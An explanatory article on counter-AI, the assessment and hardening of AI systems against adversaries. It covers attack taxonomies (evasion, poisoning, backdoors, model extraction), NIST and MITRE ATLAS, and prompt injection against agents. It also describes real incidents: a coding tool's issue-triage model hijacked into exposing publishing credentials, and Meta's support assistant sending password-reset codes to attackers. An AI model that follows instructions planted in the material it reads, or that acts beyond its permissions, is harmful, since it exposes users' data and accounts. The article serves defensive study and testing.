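# Counter-AI: how defenders assess, harden and monitor AI systems against adversaries

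## What counter-AI is and where it came from

Counter-AI is the work of finding out how an adversary could exploit an AI system, making the system harder to exploit, and detecting when someone exploits it. The term comes from American defence research, where the system might pick out vehicles in drone footage or rank alerts on a military network. Companies that build chatbots and software agents now do much the same work, and usually call it AI security.

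Ordinary testing might check how well a vision system works in fog and rain. Counter-AI assumes an adversary who studies the system and deliberately chooses its inputs. In *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a public briefing from the US Military Academy, Bastian (2022) observed that most developers who think about resilience at all consider expected inputs and leave out hostile data and probing.

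### Three uses of the word

*Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a 2025 opinion piece by a former CIA official in The Cipher Brief, uses the term in this protective sense. The "offensive capabilities" it calls for are red teams, groups that play the adversary with permission and target the owner's own systems.

Elsewhere the word means defeating an opponent's AI, which is the kind of attack that protective counter-AI has to deal with. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes how the Chinese military teaches "counter-AI warfare" against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, the Red commander scattered decoy guns and imitation unit signatures over the range. Blue's AI-assisted targeting picked them out, and Blue's artillery gave away its own positions by firing on them. Blue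 had lost more than half its fire units when exercise control called a halt. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence site, proposes "hybrid counter-AI" as a niche for a country that cannot outspend China or the United States, and looks for weak points in AI's dependence on data and predictability. The idea is also current in Washington, where Probasco's *The Data Is the Target* (2026) treats corrupting data as a military strategy that AI analysis has made possible.

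Network defenders also use "counter-AI" to mean stopping attackers who use AI. When someone asked a US defence information centre about industry investment in "counter-artificial intelligence offensive tools", Payne, Friar and Smedley (2024), in *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques*, took the ambiguous phrase to be about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They answered that the best counter to offensive AI tools was defensive AI tools. The same centre had hosted Bastian's 2022 briefing, which used "counter-AI" to mean protecting AI systems. The contractor Booz Allen uses the term for traps for AI-driven intruders, such as false credentials and decoy services, though its text now reads "counter SI" (Sant-Miller, *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*). SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name in the same rebrand, according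 to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

These uses overlap. For example, a trap that confuses an intruder's AI agent protects a network by defeating an opponent's model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, offers a workable test based on an attack's effect. An attack falls within counter-AI if it makes an AI system fail, whether through a network intrusion, radio interference or a doctored image. Using AI to break into an ordinary computer falls outside it.

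### What a trained model is, and how it goes wrong without a break-in

Most modern AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers can train a model to tell a truck from a dog without writing rules for doing so. They run labelled examples through the model, measure how far its answers are from the labels, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times.

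*AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin et al., 2019), a survey from the defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a training set of a million video clips, each about three seconds long. Human observers labelled each clip with one of roughly 380 actions. Some labels were clear, such as "barking" for a clip of a dog barking, but "cramming" could mean a student studying before an exam or somebody stuffing things into a box. In a 2018 competition on this material, with no adversary involved, the winning models ranked the correct label first about 30% of the time and in their top five about 60% of the time.

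When training ends, developers usually fix the model's weights and put it into operation. During operation, also called inference, the model computes answers from new input. An adversary can attack at either stage, by corrupting the training data to change what the model learns or by tampering with the finished model's input while leaving its weights alone.

The simplest kind of image model shows why the second is possible. Let x₁ to xₙ be the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, and let the model compute a score:

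s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The w's are the weights, and b is another number learned in training. If s is above zero, the answer is "truck"; otherwise it is "dog". In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, n is 10,000. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a truck scores 0.6. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0001. But if all 10,000 pixels change by that amount, each made brighter or darker according to the sign of its weight so that every change lowers the score, the score drops by 1, to −0.4. The answer is now "dog", though a person would struggle to see any difference between the two pictures.

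These figures are invented, and real image models are more complicated. They have many layers. The early ones respond to edges, and the later ones respond to shapes and whole objects. Small changes can still add up. Wenke Lee, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* that altering a few pixels can sometimes make a model mistake a truck for a dog.

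In such a case the program correctly processes input that an adversary chose, and nobody has stolen a password or altered any code. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical pattern on a military vehicle that makes a drone's vision system classify the vehicle as civilian infrastructure, which it says takes "no hacking whatsoever". The attack is also hard to detect with conventional security monitoring because the system still behaves normally in most circumstances.

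Attackers can fool a model by altering physical objects as well as pixels. *Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez, Malyska and colleagues, 2019), another Lincoln Laboratory study, describes how researchers put a sticker on a stop sign and got a model to read it as a speed limit sign. The study classifies this as poisoning, the corruption of training data or of the model itself. Most people would now call it evasion, because the sticker changes only the input to a finished model. Lee described an attack that did corrupt training data. His team once fooled a computer worm detector by sending fake network traffic alongside the real attack, which manipulated the data the detector learned from.

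Ordinary break-ins still matter, because a model is only one part of a larger system. In the process Gadepally and colleagues describe, sensors and other sources supply raw data, a conditioning step cleans and labels it, algorithms extract patterns from it, and a person uses the result to make a decision. By some accounts, conditioning alone takes nearly 80% of development time. An adversary can interfere at any of these stages, and Martinez and colleagues add supply-chain risks.

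### From camouflage to counter-AI

Armies have long tried to fool whoever is watching them. Camouflage hides a gun from a spotter, a dummy gun draws the spotter's attention elsewhere, and radar jamming hides an aircraft's echo in noise. Military engineers call these countermeasures. Bastian put some older ones (camouflage, disguises, forgery) on a slide next to newer ones for use against AI, such as graffiti designed to confuse a sign-reading model and images rotated or shifted until the model mislabels them. Bastian noted that the goals are similar, but the newer ones are designed specifically to defeat AI.

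This ancestry helps explain why "counter-AI" can refer to either attack or defense. In military usage, the side under observation uses the countermeasure, so "counter-AI technology" should mean something the attacker uses. Gadepally and colleagues used the term that way in May 2019, when they described the role of security as "dealing with malicious or counter-AI technology". Bastian's briefing has "counter-AI defenses" on some slides and "counter-AI attacks" on another.

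The research is older than the term "counter-AI", but sources differ on when it began. Lee dated the first attacks on machine learning to the early 2000s. DARPA's *SABER*, the web page of a programme on the security of battlefield AI, dates the first demonstrations to 2014. The two dates are compatible because Lee was referring to attacks on security tools such as worm detectors, while DARPA probably means the later work on image recognition.

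By 2019 the subject was well established in American defence laboratories. Martinez and colleagues predicted a cat-and-mouse game between attack and countermeasure, and recommended red-teaming as a key part of any AI development. In December, *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper listed by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warned that AI had become a target as well as a tool of warfare, and that special camouflage could "trivially" deceive machine vision.

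"Future NMI Analysis Study: Counter-AI" also dates from 2019. Its first author was William Streilein, one of the three leaders of Lincoln Laboratory's broader AI study. Outsiders know it from the reference list of Bastian's briefing, so it is hard to judge how much of the briefing derives from it.

Bastian was already working on the subject with colleagues from the Army's research centres and the National Security Agency. In 2020 they published *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), about a joint defence and intelligence working group. The briefing followed as a public webinar on 17 May 2022. It covers the kinds of attack, the known defences, one small experiment and two worked examples of an assessment. It remains the clearest public outline of the job of a counter-AI assessor, the person or body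 that tests a system for weaknesses an adversary could use.

DARPA adopted the term in 2025 in its SABER programme. The programme, managed by Bastian, is to build a red team with "counter-AI techniques" and tools. Here the phrase means attack methods that the red team uses against its own side's vehicles and drones to find out what an enemy could do.

### Five considerations for an assessment

Near the end of the 2022 briefing, Bastian lists five general considerations for anyone who has to assess an AI system.

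1. The assessor needs close contact with the mission. One of the worked examples concerns software that summarises public information and gauges sentiment for units engaged in information operations. The adversary there wants to confuse the analysts and to hide who is behind a campaign, and hostile posts can look much like ordinary ones. An accuracy score alone would not show which errors matter.

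2. AI systems have enough in common to justify a common process, shared infrastructure and a shared stock of attacks and defences. Bastian demonstrated one candidate, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that at the time offered 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules.

3. Some systems are exposed mainly in the physical world, through a camera or another sensor, and others mainly in the digital one, through files and network traffic. Bastian concludes that assessors need modelling and simulation, which means producing test data from a computed scene, sensor or network instead of collecting it. The slide skips the reasoning, but the likely motive is practical, since nobody can repaint and photograph a real vehicle for every test.

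4. Not every AI system raises strong counter-AI concerns. Stakes matter here at least as much as the presence of attackers. Spam filters face hostile senders every day, yet David Martinez of Lincoln Laboratory, speaking at the same workshop as Lee, used spam filtering as his example of a low-consequence task that people can leave to a machine.

5. Some suppliers cooperate and others do not. A cooperative supplier gives the assessor access, documents or staff time beyond what any customer gets, while a non-cooperative one gives no such help, whether from refusal, commercial secrecy or the lack of any relationship. Bastian mentions commercial companies in this connection, and warns in the other worked example, on network monitoring, that proprietary products may be hard to evaluate.

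The slide gives each consideration a line or two and no evidence, so the list is best read as one practitioner's checklist. It does not establish how serious the threat is, and specialists disagree about that. Bastian argues that a well-resourced adversary can readily attack AI, so assessors should test systems against known attacks and fix the weaknesses they find before anyone relies on those systems. Sceptics argue that most laboratory attacks matter little in the field because they need access that real adversaries seldom have. The research organisation RAND, for example, points out that an enemy is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. DARPA argues that only trials of whole systems under realistic conditions, not laboratory results, can show how large the risk is.

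## How attacks on AI systems are classified

No single experiment can show whether an AI system is "safe from attack", because the phrase doesn't specify who is attacking, what they can access or what they want. A taxonomy, which sorts attacks into types, lets an assessor replace that question with narrower ones. For example, the assessor can test whether someone who can only send pictures to a model can make it misread one, or whether someone who contributed a few of its training images can plant a hidden behaviour. The assessor can then report which attacks the system withstood.

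Several classification schemes are in use, and they sort attacks by different criteria, so an attack that clearly fits one scheme may have no place in another.

### Attack class and access

Bastian's 2022 briefing sorts attacks by what the adversary does and by how much of the model the adversary can see. It has three classes of attack:

- Evasion changes only the input to a finished model, as with the truck photograph.
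- Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model itself. One form is the backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a backdoor can do well on every ordinary test.
- Inversion, as Bastian uses the word, covers both copying a model by questioning it and finding out about its training data. Other authors call the copying "extraction". The difference matters because extraction mainly hurts the vendor, while inversion can expose the people whose faces or records are in the training data.

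Bastian then describes three levels of access. With white-box access, the adversary sees the model's internals, including its weights. This could happen because the developer used open-source parts that the adversary recognises, or because someone broke into the code base. With black-box access, the adversary sees only inputs and outputs, perhaps by capturing a device that contains the model or by repeatedly querying an online service. With hidden-box access, the adversary cannot reach the model and can only make assumptions about it, such as by guessing the other side's surveillance tactics and the AI behind them.

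An adversary who cannot see the real model can build a stand-in, called a proxy model, and design an attack against it. If the attack also works on the real model, researchers say it transfers.

Three classes and three levels make a grid of nine cells. For each cell, the assessor asks whether an adversary could realistically be in that position and, if so, what test would imitate them. Bastian drew the grid for the briefing's two worked examples, on public information and network monitoring, and noted that a proxy might be hard to build for either. In the network system, the data is heavily processed before it reaches a model, so an adversary might guess the right kind of model and still give it the wrong kind of input.

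An earlier scheme by Gadepally and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory classifies attacks by access, agenda and attack pipeline. Access means much the same as in Bastian's grid. Agenda is what the adversary wants, from lowering a model's confidence to taking control of the whole system. Attack pipeline is where the adversary strikes, for instance at a sensor, the stored data or the model's weights.

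The agenda dimension separates attacks that Bastian's grid puts together. Suppose one adversary fills a training set with junk to make the model unreliable, and another plants a backdoor. Both are poisoning, but a drop in overall accuracy would reveal only the junk, so the assessor needs two tests. The pipeline dimension similarly separates evasion attacks, because painting a vehicle and tampering with the camera require different tests and defences.

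Because the three dimensions are open-ended, they do not give a short list of combinations to work through. Gadepally and colleagues offer the dimensions as guidelines and acknowledge that they are not independent. For example, an adversary who wants control of a system usually needs access to many of its parts.

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security extended the pipeline idea to cover a system's life from planning and data collection to training, evaluation and operation. They found vulnerabilities even at the planning stage, when a developer chooses a ready-made network or software framework that may already contain a backdoor.

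### NIST's taxonomy

The most detailed of these schemes comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides AI into predictive systems, which assign a label or a number to an input, and generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. It then sorts the attacks on each type by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

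An attacker targeting predictive AI may want to stop others from getting timely and reliable answers (availability), make the system give answers that suit the attacker (integrity), or learn something confidential about the model or its training data (privacy). Generative AI adds a fourth goal, getting past the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce (misuse).

This breaks Bastian's single inversion column into four:

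- model extraction
- reconstruction of training data
- membership inference, which asks whether a particular record was in the training data
- property inference, which asks about the data as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute

Revealing that a person's record was in a model's training set can be damaging in itself. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set learns the diagnosis. An assessor can check for this risk by comparing the model's error on its training records with its error on similar records that weren't used in training. If the gap is large, an attacker can use the model's error on a record to infer whether that record was in the training set.

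NIST's scheme also covers energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker sends inputs that make a model unusually slow or expensive to run. The 2022 grid has no category for these attacks, since the model's answer may still be correct.

Vassilev and colleagues also improve the classification by separating what an attacker knows from what an attacker can change. For example, someone who uploads photographs to a public website may be able to change a model's training data without knowing anything about the model. They further distinguish attackers who control the labels on training data from those who do not. Poisoning the data without controlling the labels typically takes more samples but is more realistic.

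The names for access levels do not line up, which can cause trouble when one assessor reads another's results:

| What the adversary has | Bastian's term | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the model | White box | White box |
| Partial knowledge, such as the design without the weights | No separate term | Grey box |
| Inputs and outputs only | Black box | Black box |
| Assumptions only | Hidden box | Black box |

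When a vendor reports that a product "resisted black-box attacks", buyers should ask how it was tested, because the phrase could mean that testers sent it a million queries or that they worked from a proxy and never accessed the product itself.

As of 2026, the March 2025 NIST text by Vassilev and colleagues is still the current edition. Its index gives each attack its own number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Vassilev expects the numbers to help companies build products that check compliance. In June 2025 NIST acknowledged an error on a page of the index and left the correction for a future update.

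### Prompt injection and agents

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this, and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types commands into an ordinary form and the database runs them.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise their unread email, and one message contains text telling the assistant to forward other messages to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attacker receives the user's private mail without ever having had an account on the system.

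NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection. In *direct* prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the application designer's instructions. A jailbreak, which is an attempt to get past restrictions on what a model may produce, is one kind of direct attack. The distinction matters for testing because a direct attack targets the operator, while an indirect one often harms the user.

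These attacks don't fit well into the 2022 grid. Evasion is the closest category, since the attacker alters the input to a finished model. But Bastian defined evasion as producing misclassified results, and the email assistant has not misclassified anything. It may even have written an accurate summary before forwarding the mail. The access levels also fit badly, because they rank attackers from weakest to strongest by how much of the model they can see. The sender of that email sees none of the model but controls a document it will read. NIST added a separate capability for this, "resource control".

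Lincoln Laboratory's scheme can cover a little more, because an attacker's agenda of system control describes a hijacked assistant quite well. However, its pipeline runs from sensors through algorithms to a human decision-maker, with no stage at which the model itself takes an action such as sending an email.

That stage defines an agent, which is software that prompts a model, uses the output to choose and run a tool such as a web browser, and includes the result in the next prompt. Each round gives an attacker another chance to insert text into the prompt, and a bad output can lead to a bad action because it controls the tools. NIST's 2025 edition has only two paragraphs on agents and describes security research on them as at an early stage. Assessors who need more detail have to use a different kind of catalogue.

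### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American organisation that runs federally funded research centres, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as drawing on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams. One case study describes how an attack on a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of more than $77 million.

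ATLAS classifies attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of the attack, such as extracting data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An assessor can combine techniques in sequence to rehearse a whole attack, which is harder to do from NIST's index of separate attack types.

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the autumn 2025 version. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques as of November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) reported that MITRE had moved to monthly releases. A joint project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase had helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and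 had extended coverage of language models and agents. The project had also begun writing rehearsal scripts for defenders, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

Many of the autumn 2025 additions concern agents, such as changing an agent's configuration, corrupting its memory, harvesting passwords from the documents it can search, and using its tools to send data out. Early in 2026, MITRE (2026) used the catalogue to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. The investigators looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers rely on. It is sensible to start testing with these, since blocking one may stop several attacks.

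### The route of an attack and its effect

Vassilev and colleagues leave out attacks on the computers and networks that AI runs on, on the ground that ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies already deal with them. Bastian's slides for SABER instead draw the boundary by an attack's effect, whatever its route. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| Route | The AI fails | Something else fails |
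|---|---|---|
| Cyber or electronic | Counts: an intruder alters a drone's model so that it overlooks vehicles | Does not count: an intruder steals passwords |
| AI | Counts: a painted pattern makes the model mislabel a vehicle | Does not count: an attacker uses AI to break into an ordinary network |

Bastian's slides give a practical reason for limiting the subject to effects on AI. The Pentagon had an established sequence of cybersecurity tests, from setting requirements to a full adversarial assessment, but no operational equivalent for AI.

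It is just as important not to restrict the route an attacker might take. Bastian marks eight points at which an adversary could interfere with a battlefield system, from the scene a sensor records to the finished model. Interfering at several of these points requires a network intrusion or radio interference, so a red team that tested only images designed to fool the model might overlook the easiest way in. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, argue that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. They add that this assumes the attacker already has access to the network, which is a large assumption for a well-defended system. They also see attackers shifting from stealing data or spreading through a network towards slowing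 an AI system down, flooding it with false alarms or making it less accurate.

Attacks that look alike can fall on different sides of the boundary. Smith and Ingram describe more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files exploited a weakness to run an attacker's code on the computer that loaded them. Such code falls within SABER's subject if it changes the way a model behaves, but not if it copies the user's files, even though it arrived inside a model.

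Agents make it harder to decide what counts as an attack on AI, because a hijacked email assistant is both an AI failure and a data theft. SABER has not had to settle this question because it tests only discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories. It seems reasonable to count the hijacking as an attack on AI, since the theft happened only because the AI followed the wrong instructions.

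### A worked example

Suppose a port buys an image-recognition service to sort vehicles at its gate. A camera photographs each vehicle, the port sends the picture to the vendor over the internet, and the service returns a label such as "tanker" with a confidence score. Anyone can open an account with the vendor, but the vendor keeps the model's weights and training data secret. The port worries about smugglers who want a tanker to pass as something else.

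The grid's access levels describe the smugglers' access, not the port's, which depends on how far the vendor cooperates.

| Access | Attack | Does it apply? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box | Poisoning | If the vendor started from someone else's model, or an insider could alter its own | Check the model's origin and search it for backdoors |
| White box | Evasion | If the vendor built on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download | Design altered pictures using the public weights and send them to the service |
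| White box | Inversion | If the vendor trained on the port's pictures and the weights could leak | With the vendor's help, try to recover those pictures from the weights |
| Black box | Poisoning | If the vendor retrains on pictures that customers send | Run a fixed set of labelled pictures after each update and look for changes |
| Black box | Evasion | Yes | Alter pictures in response to the returned scores and count the queries needed to change a label |
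| Black box | Inversion | Yes | Train a copy on the service's answers and measure how often the two agree |
| Hidden box | Poisoning | If the vendor gathers training pictures from the public web | Ask for the data sources and inspect a sample for planted pictures |
| Hidden box | Evasion | Yes | Design a disguise against a proxy model, then photograph it on a vehicle at the gate |
| Hidden box | Inversion | No | None |

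Three cells apply whatever the vendor says. Five depend on facts that only the vendor is likely to know, so the port ends up with a list of questions for the vendor as well as a list of tests. The last cell is empty because an adversary who never sees the model's answers can't infer anything from them.

Copying the model concerns the port as well as the vendor because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, extraction is often a step towards other attacks. Smugglers with a close copy could study its weights and prepare a disguise without sending the vendor any further suspicious queries.

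Bastian ran a digital version of the hidden-box evasion test on face matching. One network, ResNet50, stood in for the deployed system, and another with a different design, DenseNet121, served as the adversary's proxy. Bastian generated altered images against the proxy and fed them to the deployed model, whose performance fell substantially over 100,000 pairs of pictures. However, the two networks were trained on separate parts of the same collection of faces, so the proxy was probably a better match than a smuggler's guess would be. The test also altered image files directly, whereas paint on a lorry has to work despite rain, distance and camera angle. Given these differences, the result justifies running the test at the gate but does not predict its outcome.

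Even a completed grid would leave gaps. NIST's index suggests timing the service on pictures chosen to slow it down, because a long queue at the gate is also a failure. SABER's distinction adds the case of an intruder on the port's own network who swaps the pictures before they reach the vendor. If the vendor later replaces the classifier with a model that also reads text, words painted on a lorry could work as a prompt injection. The port would then need a new test, even though the service looked the same from outside.

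### Overlapping categories and missing odds

Some attacks fit more than one category. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and then show it to the model. In an example from Berghoff and colleagues, a poisoned model reads a stop sign correctly until someone sticks a yellow note on it, and then reads it as a speed limit of 100. Someone watching from the roadside could not tell this from evasion, in which a sticker fools a model that nobody has tampered with. The owner needs to know which it is, since a poisoned model may have to be discarded. Recording what happened and at which stage is therefore more useful to an assessor than arguing over one label.

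Terminology adds to the confusion. ATLAS lists the corruption of an agent's memory as "context poisoning", although the attack does not change the training data or the weights. Berghoff and colleagues observe that most so-called availability attacks are large-scale integrity attacks. For example, a spam filter under attack may keep running but block so much legitimate mail that nobody can use it. NIST's index lists prompt injection under all four of the attacker's goals for generative AI, so the number of entries does not show how many distinct attacks there are.

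The index also doesn't show how often each attack occurs. Nine of its 16 entries for predictive AI are forms of poisoning and only two are forms of evasion, yet Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The nine entries reflect how many varieties of poisoning researchers have invented. Vassilev and colleagues do not claim to be exhaustive, and they decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, since that depends on the use.

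ATLAS comes closer to measuring likelihood. Since autumn 2025 it has graded techniques by the evidence behind them. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. These grades help an assessor decide what to test first. But one incident is enough for the top grade, and the grades cannot reflect attacks that nobody noticed or that victims kept quiet about.

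The port's staff would probably treat a disguised tanker as a higher priority than poisoned training data, because smugglers can repaint a ship but are unlikely to have access to the vendor's data. This ranking depends on what the staff know about smugglers, which a taxonomy of attacks can't provide.

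## The case for assessing AI systems against attack before they are used

Bastian wants assessors to test AI systems before anyone relies on them. Two other Americans with national security backgrounds make related arguments. In *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a 2022 position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Jeremy Wendt calls on government, universities and industry to start building defences immediately. Jennifer Ewbank, who led digital transformation at the CIA, argues in a 2025 Cipher Brief article that developers should design security into AI from the start.

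All three regard attacks on AI as a serious threat and want defenders to prepare before attacks arrive, but they give different reasons.

### Reasons for acting early

Wendt cites research suggesting that some attacks exploit fundamental properties of machine learning. If so, a careful developer can still produce a vulnerable model, and a good record on ordinary bugs is little evidence that a system will withstand an adversary.

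Bastian's only comment on the resources needed is that attacks are well within the reach of a "well-resourced adversary". Wendt's main example of evasion, the fast gradient sign method of 2015, shows why that might be true. It uses the same arithmetic as the earlier example in which a truck was classified as a dog, and one small step is often enough. The method requires access to the model's internals, but Wendt notes that later methods do not.

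Ewbank stresses that attacks can go unnoticed. She imagines a bank that trains a loan-approval model on decades of lending records, which an insider has slightly altered. The model then turns down good applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Ordinary testing might not catch this, because developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection as the training data. If the insider altered those too, the biased answers would count as correct.

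She adds that attackers need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. She also says that few people know both security and machine learning, and that many organisations keep the two kinds of specialist in separate teams.

Most of Ewbank's examples, including the bank, are imagined, although she says these attacks "are not theoretical". Wendt concedes that in 2022 there was little evidence of open attacks exploiting most of these weaknesses. A footnote lists three exceptions. Two are entries in vulnerability databases, which record weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. In the third, criminals stole almost $250,000 by using AI to imitate a chief executive's voice, which deceived a person but was not an attack on an AI system.

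Wendt argues for acting anyway because defences take time to develop. In the early days of spam and computer intrusion, attackers frequently beat every defence, and today's filters and detectors took years to develop. Attackers have likewise overcome most proposed defences for machine learning quickly. Waiting until attacks are common would therefore prolong the period in which attackers succeed with impunity. Wendt expects a toolkit of partial defences, with no single complete solution. By 2026, Google's security staff held a similar view of prompt injection. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

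This is a better argument for funding research on defences than for assessing every AI system. An organisation can wait to test a product until it has reason to worry, but it can't quickly obtain a defence that nobody has invented.

### The assessment process

Bastian describes an assessment in three steps, with a permanent organisation to support them.

The assessor first asks the people who will use the system what it is for and who would gain if it failed. Their answers rule out many attacks, which saves a good deal of work. The assessor then measures the system's performance under the relevant state-of-the-art attacks and recommends mitigations, which might be changes to the model or to the system around it.

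The supporting organisation provides expertise, a repository of attack and defence software, and permanent infrastructure for running tests. Without these, each project would have to build its own tools, and repeating an old test on an updated model would be difficult.

The process ends with a recommendation. Bastian sets no pass mark and does not say who decides whether the remaining weakness is acceptable.

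### The briefing's three examples

The face-matching test discussed earlier is the only experiment whose set-up the briefing describes. In that test, pictures altered to fool a proxy model also fooled the deployed one, although the two models had different designs and no training pictures in common. This suggests that different models can share a weakness.

Bastian generated the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, which was then seven years old and is simple compared with later attacks. A stronger method might have done more damage. However, the briefing plots performance on a graph without giving an error rate in the text, and it omits how heavily the pictures were altered. It covers only one pair of networks, and the attack harms the deployed system "in some cases", according to a summary slide.

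A single performance score would also not show which kind of error a system makes, and this matters to users. A face matcher can fail to recognise someone, which helps a wanted person walk past a camera undetected, or it can mistake one person for another, which helps an impostor unlock a door. The briefing's pictures illustrate the first error. An assessor would need to ask users which error concerns them more before deciding what to measure.

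**Monitoring public information.** The second example is the software that summarises public information for military units, identifies the people and organisations mentioned, and models how propaganda affects different populations. An adversary could alter posts by inserting spaces, deleting characters, substituting look-alike characters, or replacing words with others that fit the context. It could also use fake accounts to hide who was responsible.

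Bastian reports that checking incoming text for errors, for instance with a spell checker, cut successful attacks by 74%. Adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples to the training data, cut them by 83%. Bastian also suggests removing posts written by bots, but gives no figure for this.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the slide gives no baseline. If altered posts originally fooled the software 90% of the time, an 83% reduction would still let about 15% through, which might be enough for an adversary who can post thousands of messages. If they originally fooled it 10% of the time, fewer than 2% would get through.

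The slide also includes no result for using both mitigations together. If they worked independently, only about 4% of the original successes would remain (0.26 × 0.17). But they probably stop many of the same attacks, so the true figure is likely to be higher. The figures also don't measure harm to ordinary posts, which are full of slang and unusual names that a spell checker might "correct". A spell checker is little help against correctly spelled substitute words, so an adversary who knew about it could switch to those.

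The third system helps defend a network. It collects data, selects the streams worth analysing, raises and ranks alerts, and suggests actions to a human analyst. To recognise unusual activity, it first has to learn what normal activity looks like. An adversary already active during this period can get odd behaviour accepted as normal and later use it to hide an intrusion. The adversary could also learn what triggers high-priority alerts and avoid it.

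Bastian recommends removing attacks from the baseline traffic and using adversarial training and differential privacy, which adds random noise to a computation so that outsiders learn little about individual records. The example includes no measurements of any of these, so it is an analysis of what could go wrong. The first recommendation is also somewhat circular. Defenders must recognise attack traffic to remove it, and they are buying the system because they find that difficult.

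In both military examples a person makes the final decision. That offers some protection, but an analyst who sees only the top of a ranked list won't notice an alert that the system has pushed to the bottom.

### Attacks on systems in use

There is now more evidence of real attacks than Wendt had in 2022. Most of it concerns language models and agents, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products. In many cases, nobody knows whether the attempted attack worked.

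#### Confirmed exploitation

In December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, set up a language model to sort the problem reports filed on its public code repository, and let the model run commands. According to the company's account (Cline, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could file a report containing instructions for the model, and from there reach the credentials Cline used to publish software.

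Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did not address the report until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, 39 days later. Cline removed the model within half an hour but deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February someone used the credential it had missed to publish an altered version of Cline's tool, which installed the OpenClaw agent on users' computers. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours.

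The attack did little harm because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw, while Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the credential but not how this one did.

A larger case involved Meta's AI support assistant for people locked out of Instagram. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker told the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address, and the assistant sent that address a password reset code. Intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

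A notice in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. It says the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later. The real number may be smaller. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound because the rightful owners may have made some of the resets. Accounts with two-factor authentication, a second check at login, were safe.

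It is debatable whether this was an attack on AI. Meta says the assistant worked as intended and that separate code failed to check the email address because of a bug. If so, making the model harder to fool would not have fixed the problem. But an assessor could have found the problem before release by asking the assistant to send a reset link to a stranger's address.

#### Attempts with no confirmed success

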